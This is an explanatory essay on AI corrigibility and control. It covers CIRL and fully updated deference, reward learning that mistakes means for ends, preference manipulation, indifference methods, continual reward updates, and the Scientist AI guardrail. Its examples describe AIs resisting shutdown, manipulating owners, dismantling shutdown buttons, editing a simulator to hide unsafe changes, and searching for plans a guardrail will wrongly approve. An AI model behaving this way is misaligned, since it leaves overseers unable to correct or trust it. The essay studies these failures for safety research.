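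Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. They raised it as an objection to work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. At first the AI has a reason to listen to people, because they know the colour. Once they tell it the colour is red, it has nothing more to learn from them, and it makes red paperclips whatever they say.

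An AI that no longer defers to people matters much less if it has correctly learned what they want. The paperclip AI is dangerous because it never considered that people might not want paperclips at all. The objection is therefore strongest when the possibilities the AI considers don't include the true one.

Astral Codex Ten also reports a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. One criticism was that nobody knows how to make a modern AI uncertain about its reward in the right way. Russell replied that this applies to deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. Another criticism was that designers would still need to get the rules for inferring what people want from their behaviour right the first time. These rules would have to deal with addiction, changes of mind and contradictory wishes. Russell compared this to finding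 the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer.

Yudkowsky agreed that the right rule would be much simpler than a full description of human values. But he argued that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong values, the AI will act on them, and having learned them from people will not make it accept being switched off. Russell maintained that the AI would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original game. He stressed that it would start from weak assumptions about what people want and converge gradually.

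An AI can discover the true reward even if it initially gives it only a small probability, provided it has enough evidence and a correct account of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. The comparison with square roots is less reassuring, because nobody can check a list of human values the way they can check a square root, by multiplying it by itself.

### A wrong model of people

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. An AI chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky plan is therefore worth 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the AI believes the risky plan is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it chooses the risky plan whatever the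 human tells it. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the expected value is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05.

An ordinary shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. If the designers instead hard-code the AI to obey the instruction, the human can ask for the safe plan and shut down any AI that ignores the request. This raises the expected value to 0.9. But the faulty AI avoids the states where the instruction works if it can reach its goal without passing through them.

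A trial period might not reveal the error either. Suppose the AI obeys people at first and acts on its own judgement only if it has predicted their choices accurately. If it cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, it may record both as the same action, predict people's choices perfectly, and then always take the bad one. Carey concludes that theorems about uncertain AIs "are no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

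Carey's error was a typing mistake, but the usual way of learning rewards from people's choices has a similar effect. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (AAAI 2026), Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. The standard algorithm assumes that people look only at the rewards within each stretch, but in practice they also consider where each stretch leads. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the learned reward for a state then equals its long-term value plus a constant, however much data the algorithm has.

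In their example of an agent that can stay in an unpleasant state on the way to its goal, with the same numbers as before, the learned rewards would be:

| State | True reward | Learned reward, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Unpleasant | −1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 |

People chose the unpleasant state because it led to the goal, but the algorithm infers that they like it nearly as much as the goal. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the unpleasant state forever.

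Something like this has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and others trained an agent with a learned reward, and it stopped on the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI that people want to shut down. If the learned reward gives it credit for steps towards shutting down, it may keep running so that it can keep taking them.

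Uncertainty about the reward would not prevent these failures. The more choices the AI observed, the more confident it would become in the wrong answer. It would need a better model of how people choose, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate ends from means perfectly. Russell accepts that people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want, and gives the example of chess, where most games end with one player losing unintentionally.

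### Could the AI influence what it learns?

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent that learns its values from experience is also selecting them, so it might try to acquire values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner wants a lawn, which would earn it a reward of 10, and a 40 percent chance that the owner wants roses, which would earn it 4. If it asks the owner and then complies, its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. But if its goal is to satisfy whatever wish the owner expresses on Friday, it can get 10 by persuading the owner on Thursday to ask for a lawn.

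Russell replies that the AI's goal should be to satisfy the person's original preferences. The owner's answer is then only evidence of what the reward is. If a lawn is worth nothing to an owner who originally wanted roses, talking every owner into a lawn has an expected value of only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the assistant does better by asking honestly. Russell applies the same reasoning to reward signals, since an AI that corrupts the signal only loses information about what people want.

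This works if the AI treats an answer it obtained by persuasion as poor evidence of what the owner wants. An assistant that gave every answer equal weight could persuade the owner to want a lawn and then conclude that the owner had wanted one all along. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an AI that served only their original preferences would ignore those changes. Designers therefore have to distinguish manipulation from honest advice, which is difficult even between people.

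### Making the AI indifferent to a change of goal

Designers can also try to stop an AI from resisting shutdown without teaching it what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts uncertainty about the reward with two such approaches. In one, the agent behaves as if shutdown could never happen. In the other, which Armstrong developed under the name indifference, designers adjust the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown.

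*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains how to switch an agent from one reward function to another. At the moment of the change, the agent receives a single extra payment:

expected future return under the old reward − expected future return under the new one

Suppose a paperclip maker expects 100 more points if it keeps making paperclips, and 30 if its goal is changed to making stamps. It receives 70 points when its goal changes, so it expects 100 either way and has no reason to resist. If it had secretly prepared for the change and could expect 50 points from stamps, it would receive only 50 for the change, so it gains nothing by preparing.

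A related method makes an agent behave as if people were always checking its work. In the paper's example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. To sell more drinks, it gives everybody a wristband. A human checks the ages of a random 1 percent of customers, and the designers can make the robot's reward depend only on those customers. Since the robot cannot influence who will be checked, its best strategy is to treat every customer as if they will be. It then gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

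These methods are attractive because designers can use them without understanding the original reward, and because they do not depend on the AI being weak. But they can be fragile, because an agent would lose nothing by deleting the rule that provides the compensation and so has no reason to protect it. In Carey's version, an AI receives compensation for shutting down once it reaches the button. It is then indifferent to someone pressing the button, but it would still dismantle the button if it could use the parts for a tiny gain elsewhere.

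A larger reward for shutting down would give even a properly working AI a reason to stop. If the designers make the AI exactly indifferent at every moment, its reward no longer determines what it does. They could tell it to ask a human whenever two options are equally good, but it would have to ask about almost everything. An indifferent AI also has no reason to warn people that its goal needs changing, whereas an AI that was uncertain in the right way would have a reason to seek their help.

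### Correcting the reward as the AI works

The March theorem on catastrophe applies to a reward that designers never correct. Marklund and colleagues describe three ways continual updating could make it less important to get the reward right at the start. People can give feedback as they watch the agent act, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn something about people's wishes from the environment.

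The simplified proof shows how much this could help. The designers needed 4 million bits because they didn't know which of a million groups of outcomes the agent would be able to reach. If the agent first finds out which group it is and then asks, the minimum falls to about 4 bits. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, then even if the agent described outcomes from that group one at a time and asked whether each was safe, about 700 answers would give it an even chance of finding a safe one.

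This works only if the agent asks before it acts and people judge its proposals correctly. In the power-grid example, an engineer might notice that the agent was loosening the safety limits and correct its reward. The engineer would be less likely to object if the agent had already edited the simulator to make the change look safe. An agent that maximised its current reward might also try to prevent the correction, so reward updates need to be combined with one of the other methods in this section to keep the agent willing to accept them.

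Continual updating seems most useful when harm develops slowly and people can reverse it. It cannot help with a catastrophe that is over before anyone gives feedback. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding reward-maximising agents altogether. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

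The system takes account of several theories at once. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug causes serious harm, and three theories fit the evidence:

| Theory | Probability that it is right | Chance of harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 80% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 10.7 percent. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would report 1 percent.

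Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to explain human behaviour without imitating it, because imitation could teach it to deceive people or preserve itself. They also want to prevent it from influencing the events it predicts. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election might help the candidate win. To avoid this, the Scientist AI could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect. Its training objective would not reward it for its effects on the real world and should have a single best solution. More computing power should therefore make its probabilities more accurate rather than help it exploit a flawed reward.

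Scientists could use such a system to plan experiments or look for medicines. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was above a set limit. In 2025 this was a research plan, and its safety depended on whether developers could train a powerful predictor without giving it goals.

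Even if they could, someone else could turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could ask it which of a thousand plans is most likely to make a company the largest in its industry, carry out the top plan, report the results and ask again. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would pick the plan that scores best on a goal somebody typed in, and that goal may have all the flaws of a written reward. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises a similar worry. Companies may prefer a system that acts by itself to one that waits for questions. Bengio and colleagues want guardrails partly because some people might deliberately release dangerous agents.

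A guardrail is more reliable against an agent that makes occasional mistakes than against one that searches for plans the guardrail will allow. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass. A reward maximiser will carry out one of these if it scores higher than every safe plan.
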